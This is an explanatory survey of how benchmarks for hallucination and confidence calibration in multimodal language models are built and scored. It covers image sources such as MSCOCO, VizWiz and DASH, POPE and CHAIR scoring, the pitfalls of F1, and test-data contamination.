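# Benchmarks for hallucination and uncertainty calibration in multimodal large language models: how they are built and what they measure

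## What hallucination and calibration mean for models that read images

A multimodal large language model, or multimodal model for short, takes images and text as input and answers in text. It hallucinates when its answer contains something that the image does not support or that is false about the thing shown. It is well calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Researchers measure both properties with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with recorded correct answers that let anyone compare models on the same material. The questions in a hallucination benchmark are designed to elicit invented details, and the tester records whether the model invents something, answers correctly or declines to answer. Some benchmarks also record a numerical measure of the model's confidence.

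*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) uses MLLM for systems that handle any mix of text, images, video and audio, and LVLM (large vision-language model) for those that handle only images and text. Other authors use both terms, and the shorter VLM, more or less interchangeably.

### From image to answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory textbook, splits the typical model into a visual encoder, a language model and a connector that joins them. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The connector translates these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and often merges neighbouring ones to save computation. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 4,096 patches, which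 averaging reduces to 256 "visual tokens" (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). These enter the language model alongside the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. The model then works like any other language model, computing a probability for each possible next token given everything so far, picking one, and repeating (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, 2026). The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of the form p(next token | image, question, answer so far).

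If the question alone makes one answer likely, a model can give that answer whatever the image shows. This influence of the text is called the language prior. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beach photograph with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model may fill the gap with "volleyball", although in the picture the men are playing volleyball and the women are playing soccer. The paper also examines cases in which the text alone led a model to a wrong word and the model kept that word when given the image. In these cases, a small version of Gemma 3 still recognised the right activity in the picture 92.9% of the time, but it rejected the misleading pairings (in the example, women with volleyball and men with soccer) only 16.1% of the time. The error therefore need not come from a failure to recognise the activity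 in the image.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit of answering without using the image to training, which minimises the average of −log p(correct answer). This average is higher for the best possible model that ignores the image than for the best possible model that uses it. The gap is I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in a training set are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the image and always gives yellow a probability of 95% does only about 0.29 bits per question worse than one that uses the image. If the colours were evenly split, the gap would be one bit. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model gets no practice in declining to answer.

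The obvious way to find out how much a model relies on the prior is to ask it the same questions without the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with four leading commercial models on six widely used benchmarks, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Some of that is luck on multiple-choice questions, but it is still remarkably high for models that were shown no image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, got nearly the opposite result. Six smaller models answered 40–69% of a set of existing questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. The two teams used different models and different questions, so neither result refutes the other, and anyone building a new benchmark has to run the no-image test on its own questions.

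### Three ways to be wrong about one photograph

An example photograph from a café terrace in Paris shows a blue bicycle leaning against a bare table, a cat lying under the table, and the glass pyramid of the Louvre in the background.

Object hallucination, the kind that researchers have studied most, occurs when a model mentions something that is not in the image, such as a coffee cup on a table that has none. A model can also identify every object correctly but misdescribe one of them. Calling a bicycle red when it is another color is an attribute error. Saying that a cat is on top of a table when it is not is a relation error (this example comes from *GLSim* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinated objects). Finally, a model may describe everything visible correctly but add a false claim that can't be checked from the image alone, such as that the Louvre pyramid, which opened in 1989,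 dates from Napoleon's time.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, call answers that conflict with the image faithfulness hallucinations, which covers the cup, the bicycle and the cat. Answers that conflict with established knowledge, such as the wrong date for the pyramid, are factuality hallucinations. *OmniHallu* (2026) defines a hallucination as any claim that the input contradicts or fails to support. This definition works well for the cup, but applied strictly to the pyramid, it would count the true date as a hallucination along with the false one, since the photograph supports neither. A benchmark about facts therefore needs a source outside the image to determine which answers are correct.

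The categories of hallucination are not clearly separated. Chen and colleagues count a wrong number of objects, or a wrong location, as an object-level error. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes both as attribute errors, along with calling a cat a dog. Two benchmarks that each report a rate of "attribute hallucination" may therefore be counting different mistakes. Errors about landmarks are also hard to classify. Chen and colleagues treat mistaking the Louvre for the pyramids of Egypt as a factuality error, though it could equally be a failure of recognition.

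Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for a confident description of an image the model never received, and "hallucination" for invented details about an input that does exist. When a question referred to a missing image, the leading models in their tests produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

### What "adversarial" means

Many hallucination benchmarks describe their questions as adversarial, meaning that they pair an ordinary, unaltered image with a question that models are likely to get wrong. Asking whether there is a cup on the café table is adversarial because cups and café tables so often go together. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, chose questions on this principle for the hardest part of POPE, their benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. Other benchmark builders have people search for items that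 current models get wrong and keep those items; Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj cite the Dynabench platform as an example. In computer security and much of computer vision, an adversarial attack instead alters the input itself, for instance by changing pixels slightly so that a model misreads the picture. A good score on adversarial questions is no evidence that a model can withstand such attacks.

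### Scoring a yes/no question

When the question is whether an object is in the picture, an answer can fall into four classes.

| | Object is present | Object is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP): a hallucination |
| Model answers "no" | False negative (FN): an oversight | True negative (TN) |

A question about an absent object, whose correct answer is "no", is a negative question. Five measures follow from counting the cells:

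- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of present objects to which the model answers "yes": TP / (TP + FN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- The "yes" share is (TP + FP) divided by the number of questions.

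F1, which Li and colleagues chose as their main measure, can make a bad model look better than it is. Their adversarial test on one image collection had 3,000 questions, half about present objects and half about absent ones. MultiModal-GPT, an early model, answered "yes" to every question. It found all the present objects, so its recall was 100%, and half of its "yes" answers were right, so its precision was 50%. This gave it an F1 of 66.7%, even though its answers carried no information. MiniGPT-4, another early model, had an only slightly higher F1 of 71.4%, but its accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 50% for MultiModal-GPT, and it answered "no" to many questions. A model that always answered "no" would also have an accuracy of 50%, but its recall and F1 would be zero.

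None of the five measures directly shows how often the model hallucinates when asked about an absent object. That is the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), which readers can usually calculate from the reported results. MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to two thirds of the questions, or 2,000, and its precision was 62.45%, so 1,249 of those answers were right. The other 751 were false positives, about half of the 1,500 negative questions.

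The share of "yes" answers helps explain such results. On a balanced set, a share far above 50% suggests a bias towards agreeing. A share close to 50% shows little by itself, since random guessing would also produce it.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

These counts do not distinguish mistakes made with low confidence from those made with high confidence. Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to its answer being right. A tester can compute it from the probabilities of the output tokens or ask the model to state it, and Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, found that the two often disagree. Either measure is calibrated if about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other level.

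Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gets 80 right and gives every answer a confidence of 1.0. Model B is more accurate, but Model A is better calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, while Model B's is 0.2 too high.

Whether A or B is preferable depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses five, and no answer earns nothing. Accepting an answer then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. Someone who applies this rule to A's figures rejects all its answers and scores zero. The same person accepts all of B's answers, gaining 80 points and losing 100, for a net score of −20. If a mistake loses only one point, the threshold falls to 0.5 and B scores 60 points to A's 20.

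Calibration does not measure discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model A is well calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence of 0.6, which doesn't help a user find the 40 mistakes. Model C, also right 60 times in 100, might give half of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and get 45 of those right, and give the other half 0.3 and get 15 right. C is as well calibrated as A, but a user facing the five-point penalty can keep only the 0.9 answers and come out 20 points ahead.

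Real models can be reasonably accurate but poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 text-only multiple-choice questions and scored the confidence they stated. Five scored worse than they would have by picking one of the four options at random and reporting 25% confidence every time, although several of these had reasonable accuracy, according to the paper. Accuracy and calibration were more closely matched among the top models. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places for the best confidence score.

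Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, gradually covered the key evidence in images with visual noise. Accuracy fell steeply but confidence hardly changed, as one would expect if the confidence came largely from the words.

A useful confidence score lets a system pass doubtful answers to a person or abstain, which means declining to give a concrete answer, either explicitly or by choosing an option such as "None of the above". Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the picture was blank or the wrong one, and the rate of unsupported answers to such inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But one model, trained four times, also declined to answer for 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the run. Because a model that declines every question never hallucinates, a hallucination count means little without a count of needless refusals.

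### The steps of a benchmark

A benchmark builder starts with public images whose contents are already labelled. The builder writes questions about them, some about absent objects, some about facts associated with the image, and some that a model should decline to answer, then checks by hand that each recorded answer is correct. The tester runs the model, obtains a confidence figure for each answer, and compares the figures with the share of answers that were right. Anyone planning to use the model must still judge how far the resulting score applies to that use.

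## Choosing images and labels from public sources

Every question in a benchmark needs an image and a reliable record of what the image shows. Producing that record is expensive. The object labels of MSCOCO, the image collection behind many hallucination benchmarks, took at least 85,000 hours of paid work, judging by its makers' figures. Most benchmark builders therefore start from images that someone else has labelled, and those labels limit the questions they can ask.

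### Photographs with object labels

Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) collected the 328,000 photographs in MSCOCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context) from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Searching for "dog" mostly produced large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned everyday scenes with many other objects. These scenes are useful for adversarial questions about missing objects.

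To label the photographs, Lin and colleagues sorted 91 object categories into 11 groups. A worker first decided whether an image contained anything from a group, such as animals, and then marked one example of each category present. Eight workers did this for every image, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it, which makes omissions rare. If each worker had an even chance of overlooking a half-hidden cup and their mistakes were independent, all eight would overlook it in only one of 256 images. Their mistakes are probably not independent when an object is very small or dark. Workers who later traced each object's outline could reject false marks.

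Negative questions depend on this thoroughness. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) explain in *RePOPE* that workers checked every image for all 80 object classes in the labels that benchmarks use, so a builder can assume that an unlabelled object is absent. A program can then write a negative question by choosing any of the 80 classes not labelled in the image, without anyone looking at the picture. Ordinary captions do not allow this because they can leave objects out. A caption for the café photograph might mention the bicycle and the cat but not a cup on the next table, and the benchmark would then count a correct "yes" about the cup as a hallucination. The assumption also covers only the 80 classes, so it cannot be used to decide whether there is a croissant on the table. It fails wherever the workers missed an object, as Neuhaus and Hein found they sometimes did.

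Benchmark builders can use the Panoptic Scene Graph dataset for questions about how objects relate to each other. Yang, Ang and colleagues (2022), in *Panoptic Scene Graph Generation*, built it from about 49,000 images found in both MSCOCO and Visual Genome, another labelled collection. Each object and background region has a mask marking the exact pixels it occupies, and the labels also record relations such as "cat under table". The dataset has 133 classes of object and background and 56 types of relation, according to *TextPSG* (2023).

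Its relation labels are much less complete than MSCOCO's object labels. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* that an average image has 11.04 objects and 5.65 relations. Eleven objects form 110 ordered pairs, so the labels describe roughly one pair in twenty. Even a labelled pair usually has only one labelled relation, although a person can be both holding a bottle and drinking from it. *A Fair Ranking and New Model for Panoptic Scene Graph Generation* (2024) reports that about 3% of labels have several relations for the same pair. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a relation does not hold, and someone has to check each negative question about relations against the picture. The dataset has no labels for attributes such as colour or shape, so Tong and colleagues had a model describe each object and then checked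 the resulting questions by hand.

### Photographs from people who needed an answer

In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) contrast their collection with photographs from the web, which someone had already judged worth uploading. VizWiz consists of photographs that blind people took with a phone app, each with a spoken question about it, such as what kind of soup is in a tin or when a product expires. Because the photographers could not check their pictures, many are blurred, badly lit or miss the object in question. Crowd workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable.

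VizWiz is a natural source of questions that a model should decline to answer, and *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew 600 samples from it to test measures of uncertainty. VizWiz is much less useful for questions about absent objects, because its labels are ten short answers to one question per photograph and do not list what else is or is not in view.

Real users also photograph things that should not become public. Gurari and colleagues began with 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them anonymously. They replaced the voice recordings with transcripts and stripped hidden data, such as location, from the image files. They then removed 14,796 entries, about half because they contained no usable question and the other 7,319 because of private or indecent content. Crowd workers looked for faces, names, addresses and card numbers, and two experts then found another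 2,693 questions to remove. Some of these showed nothing visibly private, but the experts suspected that sharpening a blurred picture might reveal something. The review protects people but makes the dataset somewhat less realistic, because letters, prescriptions and bank statements are among the things a blind person may most need read aloud.

### Photographs that models get wrong

MSCOCO's 80 classes are a small part of what people photograph, and a builder who wants harder questions can search the web for images that fool models. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein automated this search in *DASH* (2025), whose name stands for Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations. For a given object and a given model, the search runs as follows:

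1. It produces queries in two ways. In one, a language model writes descriptions of scenes that might make the tested model report the object. In the other, called DASH-OPT, an image generator makes pictures and an optimiser adjusts them until the tested model answers "yes" while an object detector, a separate program that locates objects, finds none.
2. It looks up the real images closest to each query in ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web.
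3. It keeps an image only if the tested model says that the object is there and the detector does not find it.
4. It searches again for images that resemble the ones it kept, and groups similar results into clusters.

Dozens of wrong answers within a cluster of similar pictures suggest that the model has learned something that causes them, whereas a single wrong answer may be an accident. The generated pictures are used only as queries, so the output contains only existing web images.

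Augustin and colleagues ran the search on three models, PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, for 380 objects. It found more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images, and the models were wrong more often about rare objects than common ones. When people checked a sample, 5.2% of the images did contain the object, so the detector had missed it and the model's "yes" was right. That error rate is tolerable in a survey of a model's weaknesses but high for a benchmark, where every such image penalises the models that recognise objects best.

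They used these results to make DASH-B, a benchmark of 2,682 images and 70 objects. Half of the images come from the search and lack the object, and the other half contain it. The best of the 18 models on its leaderboard, GPT-4o mini, got 86.3% right. It recognised the object in 95.7% of the images that contained it, but also reported it in 23% of those that didn't. The weakest, a version of LLaVA-NeXT (listed as LLaVA-1.6), reported the object in 89.6% of the images that lacked it. All 18 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

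DASH-B is much harder than POPE, the older benchmark of yes/no questions. The table compares four models' false positive rates on DASH-B with their rates on the adversarial part of POPE, calculated from the counts Neuhaus and Hein give for the original MSCOCO labels.

| Model | False positives, POPE adversarial | False positives, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 24.1% | 42.7% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 7.5% | 49.7% |
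| Ovis2-8B | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 5.2% | 73.6% |

PaliGemma-3B has the fewest false positives of the four on POPE and the most on DASH-B, while InternVL2.5-26B has the most on POPE and the fewest on DASH-B. PaliGemma-3B's high count on DASH-B is partly an effect of the method, because the search selected images that fooled that model. The other three had no part in the search and still did far worse than on POPE, so the images expose weaknesses that many models share. A rate of 50% on DASH-B applies to photographs selected because models fail on them, so it does not mean that a model invents objects in half of all photographs. A newer model may also have quite different weaknesses that this search did not cover.

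### Generated and edited images

A builder can also use AI-generated images. Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) built *HaloQuest* from a random sample of photographs in Open Images, a large labelled collection, and pictures from online galleries of the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They searched the galleries for combinations of a subject and an attribute and favoured pictures with many views and good ratings. Annotators then kept images, such as one of a dog wearing a newspaper costume, that were unusual but coherent and free of visible defects. The dataset has 3,202 questions about real images (217 for testing) and 4,546 about generated ones (391 for testing), with the rest used for training.

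Generated images are easy to make and can show scenes that rarely appear in photo collections. A model that relies on familiar patterns is likely to answer questions about these scenes incorrectly. But the images have no object labels, so people and language models had to write the questions and answers, and annotators had to review them.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between models' scores on generated images and on photographs. This is weaker evidence than it looks that results carry over from one to the other, because the scores ran from about 6% to 79%, and over such a wide range almost any two tests of the same skill will correlate strongly. Models with similar scores can rank differently on the two kinds of image. By human judgement, the 12-billion-parameter BLIP2 scored 24.8% on generated images and the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT4 scored 18.2%, but on photographs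 BLIP2 scored 14.3% and MiniGPT4 18.9%. Most models also scored somewhat higher on the generated images. A benchmark builder who uses both kinds should report the results separately.

Editing a photograph gives more control. *HII-DPO* (2026) describes a benchmark built by masking one object out of each image and keeping the images where several different models still report that object. In a photograph of a café, for example, the method would mask a cup and count how often a model mentions one anyway. The builder knows the object is absent because the edit removed it, so the image doesn't need exhaustive labels. This works only if the edit covers the whole object, including its shadow or reflection, and a clumsy edit may itself give a model a clue.

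### Images the model has already seen

Public images and their captions are also training data. If a model was trained on the café photograph with the caption "cat asleep under a table near the Louvre", it may answer a question about the cat from memory, and the benchmark will score the answer as a correct reading of the picture. This overlap between test and training data is called contamination.

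Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, measured how many benchmark test images also appear in LAION, a training collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They converted every image into a vector with CLIP, a model that gives similar images similar vectors, and treated two images as identical if the similarity was at least 0.98 and as nearly identical if it was at least 0.95. By this measure, LAION contained 4.59% of the test images in MSCOCO, 4.64% of those in ImageNet (a collection for classifying objects) and 10.67% of those in Open Images. The true shares are probably higher, because in a trial with deliberately altered copies, including crops, rotations and colour changes, the 0.95 threshold caught only 16%.

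A model trained on LAION correctly classified 67.65% of the ImageNet images that were nearly identical to ones in its training data, compared with 54.84% of a random set of the same size. Leaving out all the matches that Ramos and colleagues had found lowered its overall score only from 54.18% to 53.54%, but each model has its own training data, so contamination can still change the order of models with close scores. Contamination can also lower a score. Some ImageNet photographs appear in both the training and the test set under different labels. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was right on only 29% of the identical ones, against 80% overall, evidently because it had memorised the training labels.

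Many developers also train on MSCOCO deliberately. *SARGO* (2026), for instance, trained models on 10,000 MSCOCO images with a method meant to reduce hallucination, and tested them on benchmarks including some that use MSCOCO labels. The training and test images were different, so the models could not simply recall a picture. They could still have learned which objects MSCOCO labels and how its scenes usually look, so an improvement on those benchmarks may not extend to other photographs.

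Contamination is hard to detect from outside because the makers of commercial models rarely publish their training data. Asking the questions without the images, as Asadi and colleagues did, exposes answers that a model can give from the words alone, but it misses memorised answers that the model gives only when shown the image. Developers can compare their own training data with a benchmark. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) recommends removing a training example only when both its image and its text match a test item, because an image may legitimately recur with a different question, and a stock question such as "What is the title of this chart?" recurs with thousands of images. Yes/no questions about objects are nearly all stock questions, so comparing their text helps little. For benchmarks without usable text, the method relies on the image alone and requires a similarity of at least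 0.995, which misses many altered copies. The method also does not remove anything that the language model memorised before it was connected to an image encoder.

New images are the safest way to avoid overlap with training data. Ramos and colleagues note that CLIP's developers found overlaps of up to 21.5% between their training data and existing test sets, but none with sets that were computer-generated or newer than the training data. *MMBench-Live* (2026) therefore keeps renewing its questions, although this means that scores from different editions are no longer strictly comparable.

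### Permission, missing images and narrow subjects

A builder may need permission to republish a photograph even if anyone can view it online. Some datasets distribute only web addresses, as Augustin and colleagues do for the images that DASH found. But addresses can stop working. When Ramos and colleagues downloaded a captioned collection of about 3.3 million images, roughly an eighth of the images were missing because their links had broken. Two laboratories that download a benchmark a year apart may therefore test their models on different items.

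Web photographs also cover a narrower range of subjects than their number suggests. Lin and colleagues chose common objects for MSCOCO and dropped categories for which they could not easily find 5,000 examples. Gurari and colleagues list 14 earlier question-answering datasets, ten of which use MSCOCO images. Switching to another public collection may not help much. When Wang and colleagues mapped their images by content, the photographs from Open Images fell in the same region as those of an established MSCOCO-based dataset, while the generated pictures lay elsewhere. Since models made more mistakes with rare objects in the DASH search, a benchmark limited to common ones probably makes models look more reliable than they are.

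| Source | What its labels guarantee | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | Whether each of 80 kinds of object is present, apart from labelling errors | Many models have trained on it |
| Panoptic Scene Graph | Which pixels belong to each object, and that the listed relations hold | An unlisted relation may also hold |
| VizWiz | Ten people's answers to one question per photograph | No record of which objects are absent |
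| DASH-B | Whether one named object is present | The search chose negative images to fool particular models |
| Generated images in HaloQuest | A reviewed answer to each question | Models may rank differently on real photographs |
| Photographs with an object masked out | That the masked object is gone | Traces of the object or of the edit may remain |

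## Writing questions about objects that are not in the image

Researchers can use labelled images in two ways to test whether a model invents objects. They can have the model describe an image and check every object it mentions, or they can ask it about specific objects that are absent. Researchers first used descriptions, which proved hard to score fairly, and many later benchmarks use yes/no questions instead.

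### Counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to test the captioning programs of the time. It has two versions, and lower is better in both:

- CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

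Suppose a model describes the café photograph as "a bicycle leaning against a table with a cup on it, and a cat underneath". One of the four objects it mentions, the cup, is not in the photograph, so CHAIR_i for this caption is 1/4. For CHAIR_s, the whole caption counts as a failure.

To check a caption, a program splits it into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms for MSCOCO's 80 object classes, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It then looks for each object both in the image's labels and in captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both. MSCOCO labels only dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, so with the labels alone the program would count a correct mention as a hallucination.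 Human captions alone leave out too many objects. The program ignores words outside the 80 classes, so a model that put the Eiffel Tower behind the café instead of the Louvre pyramid would not be penalized.

The usual measures of caption quality missed many of these errors. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one program's caption added a bench that wasn't there. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, while a caption without the bench scored 0.54. On the main test set, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the program. Training a program to maximise CIDEr often increased this share, which rose from 8.4% to 13.6% for a program called TopDown.

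Multimodal models write longer captions than those programs did, and the length depends on how the request is worded. Li and colleagues gave five models two requests that mean nearly the same thing, "generate a short caption of the image" and "provide a brief description of the given image".

| Model | CHAIR_i, short caption | CHAIR_i, brief description | Average caption length, short caption / brief description |
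|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.6% | 2.5% | 8.5 / 7.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7% | 9.2% | 24.7 / 116.2 |
| LLaVA | 10.5% | 18.8% | 64.3 / 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1% | 18.2% | 11.6 / 45.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8% | 30.2% | 35.8 / 98.5 |

LLaVA does slightly better than MultiModal-GPT on the first request and slightly worse on the second, so even the ranking depends on the wording. LLaVA's CHAIR_s changed even more, rising from 32.7% to 62.7%. Part of that rise is expected because longer captions have more chances to include an invented object. If each object mentioned has an independent 10% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects contains an invention 27% of the time and a caption with eight objects 57% of the time. CHAIR_i is a rate per object, so this arithmetic does not explain why it rose too. It may have risen because a model names the obvious objects first and then fills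 out a longer description with likely ones. But length can't fully explain the results, because MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions and had half LLaVA's rate.

InstructBLIP's low scores have the opposite problem, since a very short caption has little room for mistakes. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) therefore recommends reporting F1 alongside CHAIR. F1 falls when a caption leaves out objects that are present, so it helps identify models that hallucinate less only because they describe less.

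Researchers still use CHAIR, usually with a fixed request. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks every model to describe the image in detail and limits answers to 512 tokens. Fixing the request lets readers compare models within one study, but not with scores from a study that used a different request or limit.

### How POPE chooses absent objects

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid captions altogether. They built it as follows:

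1. They drew 500 images at random from MSCOCO's validation set, using only images with more than three labelled objects.
2. For each image they wrote three questions about objects in the labels, of the form "Is there a cat in the image?" The correct answer is "yes".
3. They wrote three more questions in the same form about objects missing from the labels. The correct answer is "no".
4. They did this with three different rules for choosing the missing objects, which gave three sets of 3,000 questions, each half "yes" and half "no".

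The random rule allows any object that is missing from the image. The popular rule takes the three missing objects that are most common in the whole collection. The adversarial rule takes the three missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

The café photograph has only three objects that MSCOCO labels (the bicycle, the table and the cat), which is one too few, so suppose that it also shows a chair and that nobody is in view. The questions might then be about these objects, though the real popular and adversarial choices would depend on counts over the whole collection:

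| Set | Present objects | Absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | bicycle, cat, chair | giraffe, toaster, kite |
| Popular | bicycle, cat, chair | person, car, cup |
| Adversarial | bicycle, cat, chair | person, cup, bottle |

Hardly any model would wrongly report a giraffe in a photo of a café. The cup is in both of the harder sets because common objects appear alongside nearly everything.

The two harder rules are based on mistakes Li and colleagues saw in captions. For the four models they examined, 42–55% of the invented objects in an average image were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO. Ten objects picked at random from the 80 would account for 12.5%. In images with a dining table, 56–66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. These figures support both rules but don't show the separate effect of each, because the two lists of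 ten probably overlap. The models had also learned to follow instructions largely from data based on MSCOCO, so MSCOCO's statistics were a good guide to which objects they would invent. A model with different training may invent different objects. The search method DASH finds cases that cause errors by testing models directly instead of counting objects.

POPE can also use images without human labels. Li and colleagues used a program called SEEM to label the objects in similar MSCOCO images, then built the questions from those labels. The three models they tested ranked in the same order as with human labels, but InstructBLIP's accuracy on the adversarial set fell from 74.4% to 62.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to SEEM's finer-grained labels. Another possible cause is that SEEM misses some objects, so a correct "yes" about one of them counts as a hallucination. With automatic labels,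 the ranking of models is safer to use than their scores.

Later versions add images from two question-answering collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses this larger set with the corrected MSCOCO labels from RePOPE. *Beyond Logits* (November 2026) also tests on all three collections.

### Turning a POPE score back into counts

InstructBLIP was the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested. On the adversarial set it had a recall of 93.33%, which is 1,400 of the 1,500 present objects. It answered "yes" to 68.97% of the 3,000 questions, or 2,069, so the other 669 "yes" answers were about absent objects. The same calculation for the other two sets gives this table:

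| InstructBLIP | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,409 | 247 | 88.7% | 16.5% |
| Popular | 1,409 | 468 | 81.4% | 31.2% |
| Adversarial | 1,400 | 669 | 74.4% | 44.6% |

The model recognised present objects equally well in all three sets. Its false positives nearly tripled between the random and the adversarial set, so the choice of absent objects explains almost the entire fall in accuracy. The model reported nearly half of the absent objects as present, which is considerably worse than an accuracy of 74.4% and an F1 of 78.5 suggest.

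On a set with equal numbers of present and absent objects, F1 depends only on accuracy and the share of "yes" answers:

F1 = (accuracy + "yes" share − 0.5) / ("yes" share + 0.5)

This is why always answering "yes" gave MultiModal-GPT an F1 of 66.7, while a model that guessed "yes" half the time would get about 50. F1 can also rank two useful models in the wrong order for someone who mainly wants to avoid hallucinations. If two models both have an accuracy of 75%, but one answers "yes" to 30% of the questions and the other to 70%, their F1 scores are 68.8 and 79.2. The model with the higher F1 wrongly answers "yes" to 45% of the questions about absent objects, and the other to only 5%.

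For this reason, the share of "yes" answers should be reported with every F1 score. In 2023, LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT all showed a serious bias, answering "yes" to about 99% or more of the adversarial questions. One likely cause is training with too few examples whose correct answer is "no", an explanation that *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests for several models of that period.

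Later multimodal models do not always show this bias. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a successor to LLaVA, on the adversarial set and found that it answered "yes" to 45.2% of the questions. It reported seeing 182 of the 1,500 absent objects (12.1%) and missed 326 of the 1,500 present ones (21.7%). Because this model misses objects more often than it invents them, a method that reduced hallucination by making it answer "no" more often could easily do more harm than good.

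Jayakumar and Thilak also measured the model's attention to the image, meaning the weight its internal calculations gave to the visual tokens. Wrong answers came with more attention to the image, the opposite of what we would expect if adversarial questions worked by making the model ignore it. This is a reason to doubt that the language prior works simply by reducing attention to the image, though attention is only a rough guide to what information a model takes from an image.

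### Sensitivity to wording and to the scoring program

Li and colleagues argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR when the prompt wording changes. They gave LLaVA four versions of the POPE question, such as "Can you see a cup in the image?", and four versions of the caption request. POPE's F1 ranged from 66.67 to 68.65, with a standard deviation of 0.78. CHAIR_i ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.22.

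LLaVA was a poor model for this test. With the standard wording, it answered "yes" to 95.4% of the questions in the random set and had an F1 of 68.65. At that "yes" share, F1 could only range from 62.4, if every "no" were wrong, to 68.8, if every "no" were right. All four wordings gave results within two points of 66.7, the score for always answering "yes". The test therefore shows that LLaVA kept answering "yes" under all four wordings, but it gives little evidence about a model that can distinguish present objects from absent ones. InstructBLIP, which had a "yes" share of 55% on the random set, would have been a better choice.

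Short answers are also harder to score than they look. Jayakumar and Thilak examined a method that compares the model's next-token scores for "yes" and "no" and takes the higher one as its answer. But a model's vocabulary can contain several versions of each word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Across 9,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B always answered with a capitalised word after a space, while the method compared the scores for the lower-case versions without a space.

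On the adversarial set, the program counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". This raised false positives from 182 to 842, so the model appeared to report 56% of the absent objects as present, when it had reported 12%. F1 fell from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers were the same.

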